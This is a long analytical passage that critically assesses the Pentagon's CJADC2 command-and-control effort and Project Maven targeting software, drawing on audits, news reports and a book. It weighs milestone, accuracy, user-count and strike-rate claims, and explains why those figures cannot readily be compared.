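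The team coordinating work on CJADC2 draws members from the services, the commands and the Joint Staff. In briefings between 2020 and 2024, the team said that CJADC2 was not a program of record with benchmarks for cost, schedule and performance. It also said that CJADC2 was not "primarily sensor-to-shooter", although that was how the concept had originally been defined.

In October 2024 the team completed a document that is much more useful to anyone trying to check progress. It lists 12 functions, in four areas, that systems under CJADC2 should be able to perform. In plainer words than the original, they are:

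| Area | Functions |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Process data shared between the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon; compare the people needed with the people available; track targets continuously across domains |
| Planning | Bring the joint force's actions together for decision-makers; generate and choose courses of action; fit plans to those of higher headquarters |
| Direction | Distribute control and authorities, such as rules of engagement; send subordinates orders that leave the method to them; monitor whether forces achieve their objectives |
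| Allies | Share data seamlessly; include allied forces in courses of action; inform and direct allied commands |

A headquarters either can or can't do most of these things, so the list is a better basis for a test than "sense, make sense, and act". But the published version includes no speeds, quantities or dates, so a staff that takes six hours to generate a course of action would pass the same test as one that takes six minutes.

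Officials had good reason to drop a goal that made little sense, but the change means nobody can measure 2024 against 2019 by the same standard. The Pentagon has abandoned the first promise of CJADC2 without fulfilling it. Progress against the current list depends on what the services and commands have built.

### Demonstrations and what followed them

The Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), began as a replacement for an aging radar plane. In 2019 the Air Force turned it into a plan for a digital network. In the first of three demonstrations, held that December, it sent data from the F-22's secure communications to Army and Navy systems. In the second, an Army howitzer shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile.

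These were technical achievements, but units didn't get to keep them. In January 2023 GAO reported that the Air Force had not yet delivered any ABMS capability and had dropped the F-22 from the first planned release, partly because the aircraft would play a smaller role in the future force. The remaining plan was to fit prototypes to two tanker aircraft in fiscal 2024 so that they could relay data from F-35s. The Air Force nevertheless sought more than $1 billion for ABMS in fiscal 2026, nearly twice its request for the year before. General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the work, described the record in command and control as "too much talk and not enough action" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says*.

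Project Convergence, the Army's contribution, is a series of experiments. About 750 soldiers, civilians and contractors took part in 2020. The Army brought in the other services in 2021, and in 2022 it planned to try more than 250 technologies with British and Australian forces. The number of technologies tried does not show what soldiers later received. The Army is equipping units through a different program, Next Generation Command and Control, which it is now extending under a contract worth up to $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

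The Navy keeps most of Project Overmatch secret. The Navy's chief ordered the project in October 2020 to link ships with Army and Air Force units, and the service hoped to field the first systems in 2023. It requested the project's fiscal 2022 funding in three classified budget lines. Navy officials told GAO around the end of 2022 that they were working on gaps specific to the Navy, which suggests that links to the other services would come later. The public record is not enough to determine whether the Navy fielded the first systems in 2023, so Overmatch should be listed as "unknown".

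The strongest public evidence of progress comes from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). Hicks told the CDAO to relaunch them in 2022, and the Pentagon had held 12 by the time of the 2025 audit. They take place about every three months, and each builds on the one before. Participants use live data on operational networks, which is a harder test than a simulation.

Palmieri described the seventh event to an audience in January 2024, and Breaking Defense's *First version of all-service battle network is ‘real and ready now’* quoted her account. The organizers digitized targeting data and asked whether it could travel from a combatant command, one of the 11 headquarters that direct US operations, to the unit that would fire. They also asked whether that unit could confirm it had received the data, and whether the data was good enough to fire on. The eighth event, in December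 2023, repeated this with more weapons. Each question has a yes or no answer, so her description is more useful to an outsider than most official definitions of CJADC2.

Planners at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used to get a proposed operation from one group and supply information from another, then combine the two in documents and slides to see whether the plan was feasible. In another experiment, the CDAO connected the two data systems, so planners can now see immediately where a plan would run into supply problems and adjust it. Some of the commands GAO interviewed have adopted the tool. Central Command also says that data tools from an experiment have increased tenfold the number of targets it can identify and act on in a day.

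These results come from the people who ran or used the experiments, and GAO reported them without measuring them independently. The logistics example is still persuasive because it describes a specific task and how it was done before and after the change. By contrast, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs a similar series called Scarlet Dragon, told GAO that 62 software updates had produced a "600 percent improvement in software efficiency". That figure means little unless the reader knows what the corps measured.

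### "Real and ready now"

In the summer of 2023, Hicks ordered the CDAO to deliver a minimum viable capability for CJADC2 by the end of the year. On February 21, 2024, she told the office's annual conference that the capability was "real and ready now" and that the teams had delivered "on time and on target". According to the Pentagon's own account (Clark, *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*), she said she could not reveal where it was or what it was for, for security reasons. She then declined reporters' questions.

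Hicks's statement left out at least three of the six things needed to test an announcement: the place, the quantity and the operating conditions. The unit was also unclear. Breaking Defense found that the Pentagon's software policy did not define her term, "minimum viable capability". It did define a "minimum viable product", an early version that users can evaluate, and a "minimum viable capability release", the first version fit for real operations. Commanders would treat the two very differently, and Hicks did not say which she meant. She called the system "low latency", meaning that data arrives with little delay, and "extremely reliable", but gave no delay in seconds and no failure rate.

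Her colleagues filled some of these gaps, though their accounts differ somewhat. Palmieri had described the capability a month earlier as "largely a connection of existing capabilities", and said the experiments in 2023 had focused on long-range strikes at sea in the Indo-Pacific. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments, said his team had concentrated on helping the combatant commands and the Joint Staff "see globally and act globally", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability* (2024). Palmieri's account suggests a tool for striking ships and Strohmeyer's a shared picture for senior headquarters, though the capability may have included both.

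Officials also disagreed about whether anyone could use the system. Hicks said a combatant commander had told her that the advances the commander expected from the CDAO were "dead in the water" until Congress passed the 2024 budget, and Breaking Defense inferred that the military couldn't yet use the system. The next day Strohmeyer said that commands were already using it in real operations, but not at the scope and scale his team wanted. *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) quotes Strohmeyer as saying that the department had delivered it "at scale".

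Outsiders could check very little of this. The eighth experiment did take place in December 2023, which fits the deadline, and Congress had not passed the budget. Taken together, the statements suggest that the CDAO had connected some existing systems, that staff at several headquarters were using the connections, and that the office lacked the money to extend them. Craig Martell, who led the office, described the capability as the first group of uses his team had tackled and "not all of them by a longshot". In the terms used for Sandpiper, the CDAO had delivered something and fielded part of it, but outsiders could not tell how much.

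Officials also told reporters that the milestone was a signal to China, which is pursuing a similar concept. Strohmeyer said it should show a pace of change "rivaling any potential competitor". Wanting to send that signal gave officials a reason to make the capability sound broad and to leave out its limits.

### What the auditors found

GAO's auditors reviewed CJADC2 from December 2022 to April 2025, both before and after Hicks's statement. They read planning documents, some classified, and interviewed officials from the services, the CDAO, the coordinating team and all 11 combatant commands. Documents and interviews are good evidence of how well the Pentagon manages the effort but weaker evidence of how well the software works.

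The central finding of GAO's auditors was that the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or track progress toward its goals. The coordinating team had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, technical designs and campaign plans for 2027 and 2030. Most of these contain classified material, but the auditors reviewed them and concluded that they did not provide such a framework. Secrecy therefore does not explain the lack of public measures.

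Several combatant commands could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. Officials at some commands, including Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, said they needed guidance on which capabilities to prioritize. Air Force officials and some command officials said the team's documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. GAO listed separate data-sharing projects at eight commands, each with its own purpose, and could not tell how much they contributed to the common goal.

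Organizations running experiments often recorded what they learned but did not share it widely. Officers at XVIII Airborne Corps said other units would struggle to repeat their results because nobody had written formal guidelines. GAO warned that without such guidelines, organizations may spend time on problems others have already solved.

Hicks's statement and the audit can both be accurate, because a few headquarters can have working connections while the Pentagon doesn't know how far the whole effort has come. Almost 14 months after her speech, the auditors found no agreed way to measure progress beyond that first version.

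### The obstacles

Some of the obstacles are technical. Contractors built many weapons and communications systems to one service's requirements, often with proprietary designs. Full command and control of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems. Programs connect through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Many of the Pentagon's APIs are proprietary or don't follow a common standard, so connecting two programs may require a contractor's cooperation and new code. CDAO officials told GAO they were having success getting suppliers to improve this.

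Dependence on one supplier is a related risk. Officials from several organizations worried that the CDAO's use of one contractor's AI software in its experiments could make it slow and costly to move to another product later. That concern has become more pressing now that Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main software for CJADC2 and is in use at every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon also awarded Anduril $100 million, MeriTalk reported, for a "data mesh" that carries information between the commands and front-line systems, but this product works alongside Palantir's and would not replace it.

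The CDAO also changed its plan for connecting data from different sources. In 2023 it began work on a "data integration layer". Under new leadership it recast this as a computing environment that links data where it is already stored, and officials told GAO that the Pentagon would have no single repository or integration layer. The new design may be more practical, but the original product could no longer serve as a milestone.

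Classification causes some of the longest delays. Command-and-control data is often highly secret because it shows where forces are or how the United States found an enemy. Each level of secrecy may have its own network, and a further label, NOFORN, bars all foreigners from seeing the data. GAO heard of one NOFORN database that is critical to cooperation among Australia, Britain and the United States, but Australia and Britain cannot see it. A military department can decide how secret its data is, but that doesn't give it authority to move the data between levels.

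Other obstacles are organizational. When money is short, the military services tend to fund their own needs before joint ones. The intelligence agencies have their own data standards and legal duties, and often don't share their data with the wider Pentagon. Using that data therefore takes extra staff and coordination, which may be hardest to find during a fast-moving operation.

Sharing data among allies also requires agreements that Washington can't make alone. Command officials told GAO that even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, the Pentagon can't put them on the same network unless those two countries have an agreement with each other. Without a common agreement that every member signs, a coalition of three countries needs three agreements between pairs, and a coalition of ten needs 45.

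The auditors found that officials knew of no organization working on several of these problems, and CJADC2's leaders said that solving them was beyond their authority.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon do three things: create a framework to guide investment and track progress, share lessons from experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two but only part of the first. It replied that the defense secretary could judge progress through capability portfolio management, a process for reviewing related programs together. GAO agreed that this could largely meet its concern if the process included clear guidance and a way to measure progress. But the Pentagon had not yet fully applied the process to CJADC2, and the missing measures still had to be developed.

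### The inspector general on sharing with allies

Three months later, the Pentagon's inspector general published a closer look at one of the five lines of effort, information sharing with partners. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) reported progress toward "data-centric" security. The Pentagon has traditionally protected data by guarding the network that holds it, so each group of partners needs its own network. Under the newer method, each piece of data carries a tag describing it, and the system compares the tag with the identity and permissions of the person requesting the data. One network could then serve people with different permissions.

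The evaluators found that this network did not yet exist. The United States shares classified information with allies over separate networks instead of the integrated one the strategy describes. The evaluators also warned that the Pentagon's plan might not comply with its existing policies on sharing information with foreign partners.

The Air Force was developing the architecture to connect US commands with partner networks, but it had not clearly defined full operational capability or even a minimum viable capability release. Hicks announced a different product, but the gap is similar. Without these definitions, the Air Force could declare either milestone at almost any point, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

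The inspector general made three recommendations, and the Pentagon completed one during the evaluation by approving a standard way to assess the new method's risks. The report labels the other two "resolved", which means that managers have agreed to act but have not yet proved that they have done so, and the recommendations remain open until they do.

### More money, but no confirmed program office

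GAO's page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open, with no corrective action confirmed. In 2026 the Pentagon considered putting somebody in charge of the effort, which could address the first and third recommendations.

Early in the year, sources described a plan for an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine Maven with the CDAO's data mesh and run them as one program of record. The Pentagon said it had "nothing to announce", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite*. On March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan" to assess whether the Pentagon needed a single manager for CJADC2 "with clear accountability for results", and whether Maven should move to a possible CJADC2 program office. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven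 directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official said such a manager would establish accountability, "which seems to have been missing". The official also warned that making Palantir's product the only command-and-control platform would lock the Pentagon into it for a decade.

Funding moved faster than the organization. The budget line that pays for Maven licenses and related command software was to receive about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion, and it plans to seek over $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, for a five-year total of more than $9.6 billion. According to budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the money would take the capability beyond "fragmented deployments". The Pentagon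 was thus still describing its deployments as fragmented more than two years after Hicks called the first version ready.

By August 2026, leaders had still only "floated" the program office. The CDAO had a new Maven director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, and an official said the Pentagon was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that the official did not directly answer when asked how far the commands had integrated CJADC2 or whether all of them could access the latest tools.

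The Joint Fires Network, one part of CJADC2, gives commanders a shared picture of targets and of which forces will strike them. The Pentagon developed the prototype with Indo-Pacific Command. An Air Force-led office took charge of the network on October 1, 2025, according to *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026). Because the network is a named product with an office responsible for it, it should be easier to judge than CJADC2 as a whole.

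### Testing functions instead of the concept

An outsider can check progress on CJADC2 by choosing two or three of the 12 functions and asking who can perform each one, where, and whether they can still do so when communications are jammed. Jamming is a fair test because the Pentagon told commanders in its 2022 strategy to train with communications "severely impacted or completely disabled". Skeptics had already asked whether the network could survive heavy electronic attack.

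The choice should follow from the war that matters to the reader. For a conflict over Taiwan, tracking targets, choosing courses of action and sharing data with allies would be a sensible set. The public record supports these answers:

| Function | Who can perform it, and where? | With communications jammed? |
|---|---|---|
| Track targets continuously across domains | Not public; experiments in 2023 passed target data to firing units | No public result |
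| Generate and choose courses of action | Central Command and some others can check a plan's logistics, which is one part of the function | No public result |
| Share data seamlessly with allies | Nobody, as of July 2025, in the integrated form the strategy describes | Nothing to test yet |

The last column shows the most important gap. Maven is cloud-based, so its users need a connection. The 2027 budget request includes $60 million for a browser-based command center to serve "low-connectivity users at the tactical edge", which suggests that the present software doesn't serve such users well. An enemy trying to cut the connection is a more serious problem than a weak signal.

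Readers with access to a headquarters can go beyond public records and ask the staff to pass a target found by one service's sensor to another service's weapon, then repeat the task with the satellite link switched off. Timing both runs and the old swivel-chair method would show how much the software helps and how much of that help remains under jamming. If the unit carries on without the link because its officers already understand the commander's intent, that resilience comes from training and shouldn't count as evidence that the network works.

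A command might do well on the three chosen functions and badly on the other nine. Choosing the three before looking at the evidence reduces the temptation to pick the ones with good news. Keeping the same three from year to year matters even more, because the Pentagon has redefined CJADC2 several times since 2019 and may do so again. If a new document drops one of them, the reader should keep scoring it and note the date it was dropped.

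## Checking a program whose purpose grew: Project Maven

The main software for CJADC2 grew out of a project to help analysts watch drone video. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, started Project Maven on April 26, 2017, with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told a new team to field software that would "augment or automate" the processing of video from small and medium-altitude drones, for the campaign against the Islamic State. The software would use computer vision to detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst.

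In his memo, Work asked for a progress report by May 1, five days later, and another every month. The team had to fit its software into existing programs in 90-day sprints. But the memo set no fielding date, number of drones or analysts, or level of accuracy. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, filled some of these gaps in mid-2017. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he said that algorithms would be in the field by the end of the year and would look first for 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

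Output per analyst was a good measure because it tracked the effect the Pentagon wanted rather than the software itself. Later accounts of Maven mostly give accuracy rates, sites and user numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether analysts ever doubled their output.

Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson later learned that he and his backers had wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from her book about the project. Maven's stated purpose therefore grew more than its actual purpose did. The memo said that the team would later take similar technology into other areas of defense intelligence, but it did not mention strikes. An analyst in Beijing or Moscow who took the memo at face value would have underestimated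 what the Pentagon was trying to build.

### The first algorithms and the first users

The team met Cukor's deadline. Gregory Allen (2017), a defense analyst, reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the first algorithms reached intelligence analysts in early December, just over six months after work began. The project had started with six people and cost about $70 million, and people had labeled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software. Allen called the result a "frankly incredible success" and said that its users praised it strongly.

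Early trials seemed to support him. Defense One (2017) reported on a Middle East test that used video from a ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several updates, the rate was around 80 percent.

Manson's interviews produced a less flattering account of the same period. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of her book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, adds that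 early algorithms labeled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the following year, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

These accounts may describe different units, so both could be true. But an article published within three weeks of the first fielding could not show whether units would keep the software switched on. Maven delivered on time but then had a gap between delivery and use, which its leader, Cukor, had more or less accepted in advance. He argued that the military could only make AI reliable, and teach people to trust it, by sending it to war before it was ready.

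By the end of 2018, Maven had reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, but many potential users there and elsewhere were still reluctant to use it. The number of sites is therefore a better indication of how widely Maven was delivered than of how much it was used.

### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google was one of the companies supplying algorithms. In 2018 its employees discovered the work and protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. The loss of capability, which looked serious, took effect slowly. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. An outsider who stopped counting Google's algorithms when the news broke would have done so more than a year too early.

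The dispute had a larger effect on what Maven became. Cukor wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and strike it. Manson told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that Google was meant to build this "Google Earth for war". When it became clear that Google would not, Cukor called Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). Until then, most units had viewed Maven's detections in the program they already used for drone video. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System (MSS).

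In 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing whether the new platform could help its artillery find targets. Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how this moved money and attention away from intelligence analysis, which annoyed some intelligence officials. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers by how efficiently his staff could handle targets rather than by whether they met software milestones. That let the developers change direction every 90 days, but it also meant that Maven no longer had a fixed goal for outsiders to check it against.

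### How accurate is the software?

In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, analysts working with XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow; much of its training data showed deserts.

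Manson's 2026 book similarly reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers gathered new satellite images and retrained the models overnight, and the Pentagon narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. Long after that, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometer.

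| Date of the result | Setting | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Middle East, first days of a trial | About 60% correct | Defense One |
| December 2017 | Same trial, just over a week in | Around 80% correct | Defense One |
| Undated, early in the project | Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus, from Manson's book |
| Undated; published 2026 | Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
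| Undated; published 2026 | Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Undated; published 2024 | Tests with XVIII Airborne Corps | Maven about 60%, humans 84% | Bloomberg |
| Undated; published 2024 | Snow | Maven 30% | Bloomberg |
| Undated, "long after" 2022 | Ukraine | Ten false detections per square kilometer | *Point, click, destroy* |

These figures can't form a trend line, because they describe different places, objects and versions of the software, and probably different measures. "Correct 60 percent of the time" has at least two meanings. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks, and the software draws 120 boxes, 60 around tanks and 60 around rocks. It has found 60 percent of the tanks (its recall), but only 50 percent of its boxes are right (its precision). Low recall leaves enemy tanks unseen, while low precision wastes analysts' time and, if they stop checking carefully,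 can put the wrong things on a target list.

At the Ukraine figure of ten false detections per square kilometer, an area of 400 square kilometers would contain 4,000 wrong boxes. If an analyst needed five seconds to reject each one, they would spend more than five and a half hours clearing them. This may still be much faster than searching the whole area by eye.

The comparison of 84 percent with 60 percent also leaves out the arrangement the Pentagon uses, in which software proposes and a person confirms. Together they could do better than either alone, since people and algorithms tend to make different mistakes, or worse than the person alone, if the person learns to trust the software's boxes. The published summaries also omit how much time the human analysts had. In one test on old video, Maven took less than a second to find a shepherd walking into the view of a planned strike, which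 had taken an analyst 40 seconds. That result is striking, but it is a single case, remembered because it went well.

The current models are probably better on familiar ground, but the old figures are not a guaranteed minimum. Accuracy can fall whenever the terrain, the weather or the enemy's equipment changes, and a war over Taiwan would change all three. The Pentagon has collected images of Chinese warships to prepare for such a war. Manson reports that in the summer of 2025 developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that algorithms derived from Maven could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. But she found that efforts to put target recognition on board drones had not succeeded, partly because the algorithms arrived late and were hard to adapt to many kinds of drone.

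### From a data feed to a strike

The Maven Smart System does much more than recognize objects. The clearest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents.

The system first combines data from sources that can include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command's version had 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models then search the imagery and mark possible targets with yellow boxes on a shared map. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike sites, such as schools and hospitals. An analyst confirms or rejects the label on each yellow box.

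If a confirmed object becomes a target, the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The strike request moves through the chain of command in the same software. Once a commander approves it, a user can send the order, watch the strike through the same data feeds and store the damage assessment.

Much of the time Maven saves comes from bringing data together rather than from recognizing tanks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same process used to require switching between eight or nine systems. Cukor has estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it. If he is roughly right, Maven would have made headquarters much faster even without computer vision. The system can therefore be very useful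 even if its recognition is mediocre, and evidence that it saves time does not show that it detects objects accurately.

Palantir later added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One tool answers questions about uploaded documents. Another provides AI assistants that can access a command's own information, and a third lets staff build small automated functions without writing code. A fourth is meant to help officials decide which intelligence they may release to allies. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. They do not find the targets in the imagery. These descriptions show which features exist, but not how often staffs use them or how good the suggestions are.

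The supplier of these models is also changing. Until 2026 the language tools ran on Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. That year Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide models for classified networks, though CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would work inside Maven. Any result a staff achieved with one model would need to be checked again with its replacement.

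### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven's value comes from Probasco's study. She wrote that XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many officers consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US history.

The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The comparison is therefore between an exercise and a war. In an exercise, the organizers choose the targets, no enemy is jamming the network or hiding among civilians, and a mistake kills nobody. Probasco does not say whether "performance" means targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or something else, and she gives no value for either cell. She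 was writing about how the corps and its contractors developed the software, and she deliberately left out details of how it works in operations.

The two head counts may not cover the same work either. Probasco saw several company engineers working beside the soldiers during an exercise, and many other people labeled images, maintained the cloud servers and built the algorithms. A full comparison of staffing would include all of these people and any support staff the Iraq cell had outside its own 2,000.

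The result still deserves weight despite those limits. The reported ratio is 100 to one, but even at 10 to one, a corps could do with 200 people what used to take 2,000. A smaller headquarters is also easier to hide and move. The study is good evidence of a large saving in labor under exercise conditions, but it doesn't show that the 20 people made better choices.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided that work evenly and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. C4ISRNET reported in August 2024 that the corps could pass a target in under a minute. Both figures describe speed, and the accuracy of the box on the screen matters more when people have less time.

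The corps's output in a real war was smaller but still impressive. From 2022 it used Maven to find what officials carefully called "points of interest" for Ukraine. Kraus reports that it passed along 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The Ukrainians then had to decide what to hit and find the weapons to do it.

### Where "tenfold" comes from

There are three prominent claims that Maven or related tools produced a tenfold increase in targets. Central Command told GAO that data tools from an experiment had produced such an increase. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran much of Maven from 2022, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. CSIS wrote that the strikes on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran were a tenfold increase over what had been possible before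 the Maven Smart System.

These three apparent confirmations may all go back to one internal estimate. The first two come from organizations that use or manage the software, and neither published how it counted. CSIS gives no separate source for its baseline, and the ratio of "more than 1,000" to "under 100" is the same one the NGA official used.

That baseline is also doubtful as a general description of what US forces could do. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* puts the first day's strikes on Iran at nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. By that comparison, US forces hit more than 500 targets in their opening attack on Iraq, 14 years before Maven existed, and the increase is closer to twofold than tenfold. The official may have meant only targets that a staff finds and strikes without a list drawn up before the war. A tenfold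 rise in those would be a real achievement, but it would not apply to the opening day of a planned campaign.

The NGA official also said that language models had increased the figure another fivefold, to 5,000 targets a day. That would mean hitting one every 17 seconds around the clock. The figure is what the official believed the United States could do, and no public record shows it happening. Ten days at that rate would require 50,000 bombs and missiles, even if each target needed only one.

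### The first day in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and they used Maven. Manson has reported that both Maven and Claude played a part. Central Command's leader said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It is much harder to say how many of those strikes depended on the software.

Planners had probably identified many of the targets before the war, as staffs do before a campaign like this. Maven should have helped most with the others, which were moving or newly discovered. The public totals do not separate the two groups. They also do not show how many targets the computer vision found first, or how many strikes hit something other than the intended target.

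The later totals suggest that software did not limit the campaign. Manson recalled that the count had reached about 6,000 after ten days. If the first day accounted for 1,000, the average over the next nine was around 550. By late March the count was 7,800. Maven presumably did not get worse during those weeks. More likely, the easiest targets were gone, and aircraft, crews, munitions and commanders' priorities determined the pace. Two dozen MQ-9 Reaper drones were also lost in the strikes, according to a note on the 2027 defense bill that accompanies Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*.

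Faster software does not necessarily make strikes faster by the same factor. Suppose that confirming and approving a target takes 60 minutes, and an aircraft then needs 40 minutes to reach it. If software cuts the first step to one minute, that step is 60 times faster, but the whole process drops only from 100 minutes to 41. To speed it up further, a commander would need more aircraft in the air or longer-range weapons.

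Together, the 2003 comparison and the Georgetown study suggest that Maven may have changed the number of people needed more than the number of targets struck. A force with thousands of staff and months to plan could already hit hundreds of targets on the first day. If a much smaller staff can now do the same, or can keep finding new targets once the original list runs out, that is an important gain that the total number of strikes will not show.

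### Counting the users

In the spring of 2025, NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told Defense Daily that use of the Maven Smart System had quadrupled in a year to about 20,000 users. This figure is firm in the sense that a named official responsible for the program gave it. A figure of 80,000, available by 2026, is much weaker. CSIS calculated it by starting with the 20,000 users in May 2025 and doubling that number twice over a year, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. CSIS says openly that it inferred the figure from this growth rate, but people could easily quote it without that explanation.

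Palantir sells the software and benefits from an impression of rapid growth. The growth rate it claimed matches Whitworth's for the year before May 2025, so the claim was believable for that period. But growth has to slow down, because at that rate Maven would have 320,000 users in May 2027 and 1.28 million in May 2028, about as many as the whole US military has on active duty.

Even an exact count of users would depend on the definition of "user", which could mean anyone with an account, anyone who logged in last month, or someone who confirms targets every day. Soldiers also use the platform for work other than targeting. In a DefenseScoop report on software tools that troops had built themselves, an Army official named Garciga described soldiers using Maven and a similar platform for "operational and administrative challenges". One tool in that report helped soldiers prepare for promotion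 boards. An account used only for administrative work raises the user count without increasing the number of targets a corps can handle.

User counts show that Maven has spread far beyond a pilot project. These counts and Maven's presence in every combatant command and all the services make it very unlikely that the system exists mainly in demonstrations. Outsiders could learn more if the Pentagon published how many people used the targeting functions each week and how many units stopped using them.

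### Two programs of record and a NATO milestone

Readers will find two dates for Maven becoming a program of record, and both are right. NGA's part of the original project, which covers computer vision, became one in November 2023, but the Maven Smart System did not. Probasco noted in August 2024 that the version XVIII Airborne Corps used had no guaranteed long-term funding, and that the CDAO paid for some of its development. Companies sometimes worked at a loss or before they had a contract.

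The second date is March 9, 2026, when Feinberg's memo on CJADC2 made the Maven Smart System a program of record as well. Bloomberg Government quoted him as writing that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing". He gave the Pentagon 30 days to move oversight of the system to the CDAO. A DefenseScoop headline that April, relayed in CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), called the schedule aggressive. The memo proves that the decision was made, but officials still had to complete the transition.

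Neither milestone is evidence of how well the software performs. The first did not itself improve any algorithms, and the software was already in wide use before the second. The ceiling on Palantir's contract, which passed $1 billion in May 2025, is not evidence of performance either. That contract covered other Maven work before officials added the Smart System in the fall.

NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025. NATO (2026) announced that the system reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026. NATO's communications agency, which delivered it, told the alliance's military headquarters by letter that the system met all of the headquarters' requirements. A separate board approved it for use on NATO's classified network, including in real missions. By the definitions used for Sandpiper, NATO's headquarters has received a complete system and has permission to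 use it. But the announcement also mentions future work at subordinate headquarters, so fielding was not finished.

NATO says it tested the system extensively, but the only example it describes in any detail has little to do with finding targets. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the software automated part of the script and the simulated enemy's responses, which saves work for the people who run exercises. NATO's version can also run different language models, including ones from France's Mistral and from Meta, so results from the American version do not necessarily apply to it.

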